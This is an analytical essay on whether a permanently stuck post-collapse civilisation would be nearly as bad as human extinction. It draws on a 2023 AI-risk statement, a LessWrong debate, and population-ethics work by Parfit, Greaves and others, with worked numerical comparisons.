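# Can a permanently stuck civilisation be as bad as human extinction?

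## The question and the exchange that posed it

A global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact, could kill most people but leave some survivors. They might rebuild within a few centuries, take tens of thousands of years, or never manage it. Some arguments in the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's long-term future) hold that never rebuilding would be nearly as bad as extinction, because humanity would still lose nearly all of what it might have become. This conflicts with what seems the natural view, that never rebuilding is much better than everyone dying. Whether the arguments are right depends partly on ethics and partly on empirical questions, such as how much coal remains near the surface.

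The comparison involves three outcomes. *Extinction* is the death of all humans, with no descendants or successors that carry on what humans valued. The other two begin with *collapse*, which is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of the technology, institutions and population that sustain modern civilisation, with some survivors. The outcome is *recovery* if the survivors' descendants later regain roughly today's level of technology, and a *stuck civilisation* if they live on but never regain it.

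*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses slightly different criteria. It defines extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, which would include a future in which our descendants had turned themselves into another species, however well they were doing. The clause about successors in the definition used here avoids counting that case as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, and ask instead whether enough capacity for "a viable human future" survives or can return. A test based on the level of technology is cruder but easier to apply. A world that ran its industry on charcoal and hydropower would pass if it could do roughly what ours can. A peaceful farming society that lasted a hundred thousand years would count as stuck, even if its members were content.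 The word "stuck" therefore describes a technological condition and leaves open whether that condition is a tragedy.

A civilisation that regains today's technology could still fare badly, because it would also regain the ability to build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens.

### Death toll, collapse, delay and permanence

People who discuss global disasters often conflate four claims: that very many people would die, that civilisation would collapse, that rebuilding would take a long time, and that humanity would permanently lose the capacity to rebuild. Only the last implies a stuck civilisation, and it does not follow from any of the other three.

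The standard thresholds for a global catastrophe measure death tolls. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is, gives two definitions. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of everyone alive, which meets the first threshold but not the second, and civilisation did not collapse.

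Even far higher death tolls would fall short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment humans inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a disaster that kills 99.99% of people, wrecks infrastructure and temporarily disturbs the climate, leaving about 800,000 survivors. The author expects hundreds of thousands of them to live off leftover food and supplies until they work out how to farm and fish, and so thinks the disaster is fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction. This is one person's judgement, and it rests partly on what the author admits is a naive back-of-the-envelope calculation.

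Collapse depends on whether the systems that keep people alive go on working. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario, from work by Gopal and colleagues, in which one or more pandemic agents disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement. The collapse comes from the loss of those services, so a milder disease could conceivably do comparable damage if it frightened enough key workers into staying at home. Nuclear war could also do most of its damage indirectly. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, mostly through crop failure after smoke blocks the sunlight. Reisner and colleagues model less soot and milder effects, and the dispute continues. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war would probably not cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with whatever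 came next.

The oldest known monumental buildings, at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, are about 11,000 years old. If survivors had to repeat all the development since then, some four hundred generations would live and die without seeing the end of it, and to them it would be indistinguishable from being stuck. Yet if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the recovery would take up only about a thousandth of one per cent of that time. The difference between a very slow recovery and none may therefore seem small to someone who cares mainly about the survivors and their grandchildren, but it is close to the only difference that matters to someone who cares about the whole future.

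The two can still become the same if recovery takes long enough, because humanity does not have unlimited time to recover. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the survival record of the genus *Homo* that natural hazards carry a chance of extinction below one in 870,000 per year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites this figure with a warning that it ignores the particular fragilities of modern civilisation. If the true rate were at that ceiling, a species with no means of defending itself would last 870,000 years on average. A recovery that needed 20,000 years would very probably arrive in time, but one that needed several million probably would not. A "permanently" stuck civilisation is therefore one that stays stuck until something destroys it, which could take a very long time.

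A society can be permanently stuck, by the definition above, in two ways. It might be unable to regain advanced technology because the ores, the fuel or the stable climate it needs are gone. Or it might be able to regain that technology but never do so, because no generation thinks the effort is worthwhile. Only the second kind of society could recover by choosing to, a difference that matters later in this report.

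In Sienicki and Sienicki's account of AI risk, a civilisation-scale catastrophe comes first, then a failure to preserve or restore what humanity needs, and only after that an existential outcome, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. They insist that each step needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. The same applies to catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. A model of nuclear winter is evidence about deaths, and perhaps about collapse, but not about whether people will be able to smelt metal thousands of years later.

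### The statement of May 2023

The exchange that posed the question grew out of an argument about a single word. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The sentence, quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the same award, did not sign. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept the text short to open up discussion of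 severe risks that people found difficult to raise.

But the sentence is so brief that readers could take it to be about either extinction itself or very large disasters in general. It names extinction, then compares it with pandemics and nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause human extinction, and thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. Whether engineered pathogens could is a more open question. At least one signatory read the sentence as being about large disasters in general. Two days after the release, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction at all. He had signed because he put AI in the same category of risk as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he conceded that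 he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

### The exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum whose members discuss rationality and the risks of AI. The post that announced the statement there, *Statement on AI Extinction*, drew a long thread of comments, in which two commenters argued about the same word. They are called the optimist and the sceptic here, after their views about recovery.

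The optimist welcomed the statement but complained that it blurred extinction with lesser disasters, which leave humanity a second chance. The optimist held that nuclear war cannot cause extinction and so does not belong next to AI. The sceptic thought this distinction was trivial, because plenty of moral outlooks give extinction no special place, and said that somebody who worried more about a 5% chance of nuclear war than about a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe would not obviously be making a mistake. The optimist replied that an endless future of growth after a recovery is far better than a future with no people at all. The sceptic answered that the distant future mattered very little compared with people who exist now, and that a trillion happy people are no better than a million.

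The sceptic then tried to show that extinction is not the worst thing that can happen by comparing two futures. In the first, a last generation freely decides to have no children and lives out its days in the care of robots. In the second, trillions of people suffer inescapable torture until the end of the universe. The first is extinction, and it is plainly the better of the two. (A third commenter, a parent, disagreed with the general point and would have accepted an enormous amount of suffering to keep humanity in existence.) In the same comment, the sceptic added a more practical worry. Humanity has already taken the resources that were easiest to reach, so if a pandemic or a nuclear war cut the population down to millions, there would be a fair chance that it never recovered.

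The optimist doubted it. Humanity had gone from Göbekli Tepe to the present in 11,000 years, so even survivors who had forgotten all of modern learning would hardly need a million to do it again, and the biosphere might last a billion. They might even breed themselves to be more intelligent. The sceptic thought this made progress look too automatic, because each step in technology has had to pay for itself at the time. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were economic only at the mines, where nobody had to transport the fuel, and people have since dug up the easily reached coal. Extra intelligence would not supply the missing materials, and even intelligent people might decline to make themselves poorer for a project that would pay off long after their deaths.

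The optimist understood the sceptic to be arguing that humanity might fall into a hopeless trap, one so terrible that it was perhaps as bad as everyone dying quickly, or worse. The optimist replied that if the trap is terrible in a way that ought to affect anyone's decisions, it ought to affect the decisions of the people inside it, who then have good reason to work on getting out.

The sceptic denied having made the first claim and said that stasis is not worse than extinction, since people lived in the Middle Ages too. The sceptic had argued that anyone whose guiding aim is for humanity to recover and go on to grow has more than extinction to fear, because a permanent fall to pre-industrial life would also defeat that aim. The sceptic was following the logic of this aim without sharing it, and added that many of the clever people in a trapped civilisation would probably pursue quicker returns.

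The thread supports the sceptic. The comment that first raised the prospect of never rebuilding also said explicitly that stasis would be better than immediate extinction, though bad for anyone who cares about the long term. The misreading is understandable because the remark came straight after a comparison in which extinction was the lesser evil. The optimist accepted the correction and then made a more modest claim, that escape would require only one society, at some time in a billion years, to take up the project and keep at it.

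So neither commenter defended the position that the optimist attacked. That position, the *trap argument*, combines a factual claim, that a collapse may leave survivors permanently stuck, with a moral claim, that this would be about as bad as extinction. The sceptic believed that humanity might well stay stuck but did not hold the values that would make this nearly as bad as extinction. The optimist's values supported the moral claim, but the optimist did not believe that humanity would stay stuck. A person could consistently accept both claims, and that is the view the optimist has to answer with the *escape argument*.

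The exchange stopped there, with three questions open. How bad is being permanently stuck compared with extinction, and how much does the answer depend on whether we count the lives of people who might have existed but never will? Would a stuck civilisation stay stuck, given what survivors would inherit from us and what we would already have used up? And if the trap argument is right about how bad this would be, is that a reason for the people living in it, or only for someone looking at the whole of history from outside?

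## The case that being stuck loses almost as much as extinction

The moral half of the trap argument starts from the thought that extinction is terrible mainly because of the future it prevents.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known version of the argument's starting point is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Everything that has happened so far may therefore be a tiny fraction of civilised history, and killing the last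 1% of people would prevent the rest.

Parfit expected two groups to regret extinction for different reasons. Classical utilitarians hold the *total view*, that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, summed across all lives, so for them extinction would mean losing an enormous amount of happiness. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would regret extinction because the greatest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

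A stuck civilisation might disappoint the second group less than one would expect. Parfit thought the field with the most room for progress was non-religious ethics, which depends more on literacy and leisure than on coal. People who never regained the steam engine could conceivably make great progress in moral philosophy or poetry, even if they made none in physics.

Parfit's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the surviving 1%, about 80 million people today, would rebuild. Otherwise, the rest of civilised history would not follow the second outcome. V is the value of the whole future after peace, and q is the chance that the survivors recover and then do as well as we would have done. If V is so large that the deaths themselves, and anything a stuck civilisation might achieve, are small in comparison, the future after a war that kills 99% is worth about qV. Going from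 peace to that war loses (1 − q)V, and going from that war to extinction loses qV.

So Parfit's ordering holds only if recovery is more likely than not. At a 90% chance of recovery, the step to extinction is nine times as large as the other step, which perhaps counts as "very much greater". At 10% the ordering flips, and most people are right about which step is larger, though not for the reason they had in mind. Matthew Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, cites an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. By the same reasoning, a ratio that high requires the chance of never recovering to be below about one in a million.

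Extinction seems uniquely bad in Parfit's comparison because he assumes that the survivors of a war would recover. Without that assumption, the comparison supports the trap argument, because a war that left survivors permanently stuck would also destroy nearly all of V.

### Losing the future without dying out

Later philosophers defined a wider class of disasters that includes this case. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the proposed definitions and gives three examples of why a definition in terms of extinction alone is too narrow. One is a stuck civilisation, in which a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level. The others are a world dictatorship that never ends and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

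Most of the literature, she notes, defines an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and any drastic, permanent destruction of its potential to develop in desirable ways. One of his categories is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. This category includes collapse without recovery, but it is much wider than a stuck civilisation because it also includes a plateau, where civilisation keeps what it has and gets no further. Toby Ord's shorter definition, from 2020, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord doesn't mention extinction in the definition because extinction obviously destroys potential, and he treats unrecoverable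 collapse as another way to destroy it.

*Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes discussing extinction and stagnation separately, and further dividing the outcomes into extinction, collapse, plateauing and a flawed realisation of humanity's potential. It argues that people with many different moral theories can agree that extinction and collapse are bad, but far fewer would regret a comfortable plateau. This seems a fair complaint about the label "existential risk". A stuck civilisation is hard to place in either group, because almost everyone would want to avoid the collapse that produces it, but people disagree about how much the thousands of centuries afterwards matter.

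Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that this presupposes premature extinction is enormously bad, which follows naturally from the total view but much less clearly from moral views that do not sum over future lives.

### Calling a loss permanent when only the odds are known

The word "permanent" makes all of these definitions hard to apply. Greaves regards it as reasonable to define an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, but under this definition nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. Survivors of a nuclear war might farm for 50,000 years and then rebuild everything. We could be certain that the war had been an existential catastrophe only if their last descendants died out still without advanced technology.

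Talking about potential does not obviously help, because the word can mean different things. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything makes a future strictly impossible. She imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential. The same would be true of a collapse with a 1% chance of recovery. She thinks, plausibly, that a 1% chance of escape should not stop something from counting as an existential catastrophe.

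Potential could also mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity took the best available course of action. Greaves rejects this definition too, since many scenarios worry people precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Her example is dictatorship, but the point also applies to a society that could rebuild but never chooses to. The best course of action would be to rebuild, so by this definition the society would keep its potential for as long as it had the means to do so. Anyone who thinks it has still suffered an existential catastrophe must be judging it by what its people will probably do rather than what they could do.

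This leads Greaves to expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Let V now stand for the value of the future, C for the event in question, and X for humanity's immediate and painless extinction. Her test compares two losses:

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

The left side is the expected value the event removes, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would remove. The number α is a large fraction, for which Greaves suggests 90%. She thinks 50% would also be reasonable and accepts that the concept is roughly this vague.

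If a stuck future is worth very little beside a recovered one, and a recovered civilisation would do as well as ours, then the share of expected value that a collapse removes is the chance that survivors never recover. A collapse with a 30% chance of recovery removes 70% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. A collapse with a 90% chance of recovery meets neither threshold, even if the survivors do stay stuck for good. If people recovered against odds of a hundred to one, Greaves would describe the history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe". Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt use this term for an event that raises expected value by as much as a catastrophe lowers it.

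The phrase "if C" needs care, because an event can be evidence of a disaster without causing one. Suppose that, three centuries after a collapse, surveyors establish that the remaining coal lies too deep for anyone to reach. Their finding would sharply lower expectations for the future, but it would not have removed any coal. Greaves deals with a similar case, in which people discover that a dictatorship is unshakeable, by counting only what the event would cause, not what it would reveal. This method is called counterfactual imaging. Under it, the catastrophe is the collapse (or whatever used up the coal), and the survey is only bad news.

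Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She counts a loss as permanent if it lowers expected welfare across the whole of the future, which allows for a small chance of escape. But that chance has to be small over the entire life of the stuck civilisation. If the total chance of recovery is 1%, the civilisation will almost certainly stay stuck, whereas a constant 1% chance in every century would make recovery all but certain within a hundred thousand years.

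### The unit of extinction

Arepo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has proposed a scale for how much a collapse loses, whereas a threshold settles only whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. He first changes Parfit's outcomes so that humanity either dies out within a few decades, survives on Earth for the 600 million years or so until the planet becomes uninhabitable (compared with Parfit's billion), or spreads to other stars and lasts for much of the time until the universe becomes uninhabitable. He holds that the third outcome improves on the second by very much more than the second improves on the first.

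Arepo calls the interstellar outcome flourishing, and he measures a catastrophe by what it does to the chance of getting there:

cost = 1 − (chance of flourishing after the catastrophe ÷ chance of flourishing without it)

Extinction cuts humanity's chance of flourishing to zero, a loss of one *unit of extinction*. If that chance is now 50% and would be 40% after some war, the war would cause a loss of 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 units, a fifth as much as extinction.

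The chance of flourishing after a collapse is the chance of recovery multiplied by the chance of flourishing given recovery. If recovery fully restored our present prospects, a collapse with a 90% chance of recovery would mean a loss of 0.1 units. Arepo thinks recovery would not fully restore them, because civilisation would have poorer resources each time it rebuilt, and that the loss could therefore be large even if recovery is likely.

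A civilisation that is certain to stay stuck has no chance of flourishing, so under the formula, the collapse is a loss of one full unit, the same as extinction, whether the people are miserable or content and whether they last for a century or half a billion years. Arepo offers the chance of flourishing to approximate the expected value of the future. This gives no weight to any future in which we don't reach the stars. If we put expected value itself into the formula, the lives in a stuck civilisation count. The loss can then also rise above 1, if a catastrophe leaves us with a future worse than none, or fall below 0, if it improves our prospects.

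This result doesn't depend on the stuck civilisation being poor. A rich, peaceful and scientifically brilliant civilisation that stayed on Earth for all 600 million years would have no more chance of flourishing, in Arepo's sense, than a few million subsistence farmers, and an event that confined us to that future would also count as a loss of a full unit. Many people would call that future a magnificent success. Anyone who finds it absurd to rank it with extinction has reason to be suspicious when the same scale ranks a stuck civilisation with extinction.

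### Counting the lives

If a stuck population of 300 million had a life expectancy of 30, about 10 million people would be born each year. If the society lasted 870,000 years, the average survival time at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' ceiling on natural extinction risk, the approximation would leave out about 9 trillion lives.

A civilisation that avoids collapse and remains on Earth, with 10 billion people who each live for 80 years, would have about 125 million births a year, or 75 quadrillion lives over 600 million years. The stuck future contains roughly 0.01% as many lives, and about 0.004% as many years of life because its people die younger. The share would be smaller still if the surviving civilisation settled other stars. Philosophers have considered futures with as many as 10^45 lives, assuming that digital minds spread across the galaxy. On the total view, a permanent collapse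 would therefore lose at least 99.99% as much value as extinction, if a stuck life is worth no more than one of the lives it replaces.

The 75 quadrillion total is much shakier than the other, because it assumes that a technological civilisation can avoid destroying itself for 600 million years. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes a model that drops this assumption and discounts each century's value by the chance that extinction has already happened. If every century has the same value v and the same risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, however long the future might have been.

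A persistent risk of extinction can reverse the result, so that the stuck farmers produce more lives than a technological civilisation. At a constant 10% risk per century, a technological civilisation lasts about a thousand years on average and produces some 125 billion lives. The farmers, who have no means of destroying themselves, would produce about seventy times as many. On these numbers, the technological civilisation produces more lives only if it lasts at least 70,000 years on average, which requires an extinction risk below about 0.14% per century.

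So the claim that being stuck forfeits nearly everything depends on there being some chance, though not necessarily a high one, of getting through the *time of perils*, the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but is not yet secure. Even a 1% chance of reaching the 75 quadrillion lives is worth 750 trillion in expectation, more than eighty times the stuck total. But someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand, perhaps because no institution has ever kept a risk low for a million years, let alone 600 million, should conclude that the stuck civilisation loses very little.

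### A share of potential, or a choice between two outcomes

If the large total is correct, the stuck future keeps about 0.01% of it, though it still holds about a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today. Similarly, someone who was due to inherit ten million pounds and receives a thousand has lost nearly as much as if they had received nothing, though they are still a thousand pounds better off.

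A permanently stuck civilisation can therefore lose almost as large a share of what humanity might have had as extinction would, and still be far better than extinction when those are the only two options. This assumes that the lives in question are worth living. If permanent subsistence farming were miserable on balance, the total view would rank it below extinction, but the sceptic's remark on LessWrong that people lived in the Middle Ages too suggests that most of us do not think such lives are that bad.

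Which comparison matters depends on the decision. If we could remove either a 1% risk of extinction or a 1% risk of permanent collapse, then on the figures above, removing the extinction risk would save 750 trillion lives in expectation, and removing the collapse risk would save 87 billion fewer. That difference is about ten times the number of people now alive, but only about one nine-thousandth of the 750 trillion, so on the total view the two risks deserve practically the same effort.

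If the collapse had already happened and recovery were impossible, nearly 9 trillion lives would depend on stopping a new disease that threatened to kill the remaining 300 million people. By the total view's own standards, it would be a huge mistake to reason that, since being stuck is about as bad as extinction, there was not much left to protect.

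## Moral views that rank the two outcomes differently

On the total view, a permanent collapse loses almost everything that extinction would lose, but a stuck civilisation is still much better than no people at all. Many philosophers reject the total view, and some of the alternatives imply that one or both of these claims are false.

We can compare the alternatives using the stuck civilisation of 300 million people described above, which has 10 million births a year for 870,000 years. We score each life by its lifetime wellbeing, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. The average stuck life scores 10. In a civilisation that recovers and does well, the average life scores 100, there are 125 million births a year, and humanity survives for 600 million years. We assume these scores to show how far they would have to change before a ranking flipped.

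On the total view, the stuck civilisation adds 100 million units of wellbeing a year and extinction adds none. Extinction ranks higher only if average wellbeing in the stuck civilisation is below zero, rather than the 10 units assumed here.

### What a pre-industrial life is worth

Historical demographers estimate that roughly half of the children born in pre-industrial societies died before adulthood. In a stable population with that death rate, a woman who grew up would on average bear about four children, two of whom would die before adulthood. People went hungry when harvests failed, because moving grain overland in bulk was slow and expensive. Violence varied so much between societies that it is hard to name a typical rate. A stuck society might do better, since people can boil water and wash their hands before delivering a baby without needing coal.

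One could reply that past lives also held much good. The parent in the LessWrong thread thought the past had produced immense joy, love and courage alongside its pain and mourning. Surveys of living people offer some support. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites one in which 32% of respondents worldwide called themselves very happy. The figure was 67% in Mexico and 64% in Uzbekistan, neither of which is among the richest countries. But Uzbekistan is far richer than a medieval village, and some philosophers think people exaggerate how happy they are. A more serious problem is that surveys include only people who lived long enough to answer them.

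Suppose that half of the 10 million children born each year die young, and that their short lives score zero on average. The other half must then average 20 for the overall average to be 10. If the short lives instead score −20, they cancel out the longer ones, and the stuck civilisation is worth nothing on the total view. The result therefore depends heavily on how we score the life of a two-year-old who dies of dysentery, and knowing that adult farmers were cheerful doesn't help much in scoring it. A low positive average still seems more plausible than a negative one, but not by enough to rule out the negative one.

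### Views on which the unborn lose nothing

*Person-affecting* views count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the strictest versions count only people who exist now or will exist whatever happens. A collapse that left 300 million of today's 8 billion people alive would kill 7.7 billion, and extinction would kill about 4% more. On these views such a collapse is nearly as bad as extinction, as the trap argument claims, but only because nearly everyone dies in both. A permanent collapse is also no worse than a temporary one, because whether the survivors' descendants regain electricity 20,000 years later makes no difference to anyone alive at the time of the collapse.

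The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would give everyone alive the best life possible but leave them all infertile. On a strict person-affecting view, the 300 million people in the stuck civilisation should take such a pill, since it would end their poverty and deprive nobody who exists. Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. He argues that if a miserable child's suffering is a reason not to create the child, then a happy child's happiness is likewise a reason to create it.

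Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that the two cases are only partly parallel. The miserable child suffers a loss in a world where the child exists, but the happy child suffers one only in a world where the child never exists. On her *loss distinction thesis*, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it does or will exist in that outcome. The thesis implies that extinction is, other things equal, neither better nor worse than survival.

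Roberts restricts this neutrality to cases where no other available outcome would be better for the additional people. If a stuck society could dig latrines but didn't, its children would be worse off than they could have been, and that loss would matter morally. But failing to recover would rarely be a loss for the people born into the stuck civilisation with a score of 10. In a recovered society, different couples would have met and had different children, so almost none of those people could have had a life at 100 instead.

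Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can object only to the pain, the deaths and the trauma. A collapse would inflict all of these on nearly as many people, although the survivors would not have to live knowing that nobody would come after them.

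Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer that future people can have a claim to exist under such a theory. They draw on Parfit, who argued late in life that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. They add that these claims need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit. If they are right, ten million claims a year would favour the stuck civilisation over extinction, and recovery would satisfy many more.

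Most people who see no value in adding happy lives still think it is bad to add miserable ones, a combination known as the *procreation asymmetry*. If one in twenty lives in the stuck civilisation scores below zero, then 500,000 lives a year count against it, the other 9.5 million count for nothing, and extinction seems better.

Mogensen shows that, under the asymmetry, adding a group that includes some bad lives need not make the outcome worse. The example starts with one person at welfare level 5 and adds two people at level 1. By the asymmetry, this addition doesn't make things worse. Moving the two newcomers to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, because one loses 2 while the other gains 4. If the original outcome were better than this final one, it would also have to be better than the outcome with both newcomers at 1, which the asymmetry rules out. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality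 "greedy", because adding good lives can prevent other bad things from making the outcome worse. He regards this as a reason to reject the idea that good lives are neutral.

Neutrality can also cancel out good things, which makes it hard to rank recovery above being stuck. The test figures give about 8,600 recovered lives for every stuck one. By the asymmetry, adding 8,599 people at 200 to one person at 10 makes the outcome no better. But the enlarged population seems better than 8,600 people at 100, since 8,599 people gain 100 each and one loses 90. So 8,600 people at 100 cannot be better than one person at 10 either. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry, thinks it doesn't matter who the people are, and allows large gains for many to outweigh a loss for one therefore cannot say that recovery is better than being stuck.

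### Averages and thresholds

On the *average view*, an outcome is better the higher the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so new lives improve it only if they are better than the existing average. Suppose the roughly hundred billion people who have lived so far averaged 15, with modern lives above that average and earlier ones generally below it. Extinction would leave the average at 15. The stuck civilisation, with nearly 9 trillion lives at 10, would lower it to about 10, and recovery would raise it almost to 100. With these numbers, being stuck is worse than extinction, and both are far worse than recovery. If the average stuck life scored above 15, extinction would be the worse of the two.

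The ranking also flips if the average includes animals. As Mogensen notes, wild animals make up the vast majority of creatures that have ever had welfare on Earth, and there is some reason to fear that their lives are bad on average. If so, human lives at welfare level 10 would raise the average, and even human lives slightly worse than nothing might do so. Variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows, give similar results once the existing population is large.

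Parfit objected to averaging because it implies that, in a world of people in torment, having children who would suffer slightly less is an improvement. Most population ethicists regard this objection as decisive. Mogensen and colleagues found that non-philosophers tended to accept such additions when comparing concrete populations but to reject them when asked in the abstract.

*Critical-level* views set a threshold, c, and count only the wellbeing above it:

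value = Σ (wellbeing of each life − c)

If c is zero, this view is the same as the total view. If c is 5, the stuck civilisation adds 50 million units a year. If c is 10, it adds nothing, and if c is 20, it subtracts 100 million a year, so extinction is better. Recovery remains far better than either unless c reaches about 100, the score of the average recovered life.

Philosophers adopt a positive threshold partly to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. A threshold high enough to avoid that conclusion could easily exceed 10. Broome also uses a positive threshold to give weight to longevity, since it makes one long life at 10 better than two short lives at 5. Child mortality in a stuck civilisation is therefore especially bad, because a child who dies after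 a week contributes roughly −c, where c is the threshold, even if the week was peaceful.

### Giving suffering more weight

The average of 10 doesn't show how much good and bad a stuck life contains. Suppose a stuck life contains 50 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a recovered life contains 120 of happiness and 20 of suffering. If we count suffering k times as heavily as happiness, a stuck life is worth 50 − 40k and a recovered life is worth 120 − 20k. Extinction is better than being stuck if k is above 1.25. Recovery stays better than extinction until k reaches 6, after which it becomes the worst of the three because it contains so many more people.

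*Negative utilitarians* count only suffering. Karl Popper once wrote that pain "cannot be outweighed by pleasure", although he later rejected this reading of his remarks. On the test figures, recovery would contain about 4,300 times as much human suffering as the stuck civilisation, so a negative utilitarian who ignored animals would rank extinction best, being stuck second and recovery worst. R. N. Smart objected that the theory would support using a weapon that painlessly killed everyone. Mogensen points out that this follows only if the weapon kills the animals too, or if killing the people alone would reduce suffering overall.

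| Moral view | Being stuck, compared with extinction | What would change that | Recovery, compared with being stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Average stuck life below 0 | Far better |
| Only present people count | Slightly better | Survivors' lives worse than death | No different |
| Procreation asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Too many lives below 0 | Not better |
| Average, with past lives at 15 | Worse | Average stuck life above 15 | Far better |
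| Critical level of 20 | Worse | Critical level below 10 | Far better |
| Suffering counts double | Worse | Suffering weighted below 1.25 | Far better |
| Only suffering counts | Worse | Lives with no suffering | Far worse |

### Reasons that do not depend on welfare

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad even if the number of happy lives didn't matter. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the aim of maximising happy lives with the thought that humanity itself has final value (value for its own sake). According to Fanciullo, Frick likens humanity to natural wonders and great works of art, which we value properly by being disposed to preserve them. A stuck civilisation would preserve humanity for a very long time, so on this view it is far better than extinction. Recovery would be better still only if it made humanity last longer, so a civilisation that recovered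 and then destroyed itself within a thousand years would be worse than one that stayed stuck.

How the two outcomes rank depends largely on what is valuable about humanity. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways and don't clearly agree on its meaning. Subsistence farmers living after a collapse would still belong to the human species, and they could reason, love and act morally. But if "humanity" means our particular civilisation, the collapse would already have destroyed it.

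G. A. Cohen, whose work Mogensen discusses, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Someone with this bias would mourn the libraries, languages and cities that a collapse destroyed, even if a recovery 20,000 years later produced better ones, because better replacements don't fully compensate for the loss. Mogensen doubts that humanity as a whole deserves this kind of protection, given its capacity for evil and the number of species it has wiped out.

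Samuel Scheffler's argument in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* concerns people who are already alive. He holds that the imminent disappearance of humanity would do more than the prospect of our own deaths to threaten our ability to value other things. In a stuck civilisation, people could still teach a craft, plant an orchard or add to a body of songs, knowing that somebody would inherit it. They could also honour the dead by looking after what was handed down to them. These activities don't require the civilisation to recover, although some people's projects would, such as those of a surviving physicist. Trisel (2004) disputes the related claim that our efforts are pointless if humanity will end.

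Hanage thinks extinction is bad mainly for the final generations, rather than for the world as a whole or for every human being. If civilisation became permanently stuck instead, people alive now would escape that harm, and it would fall on whoever lived at the end, perhaps 870,000 years later. Recovery would delay the harm further, or bring it forward if the new civilisation were reckless.

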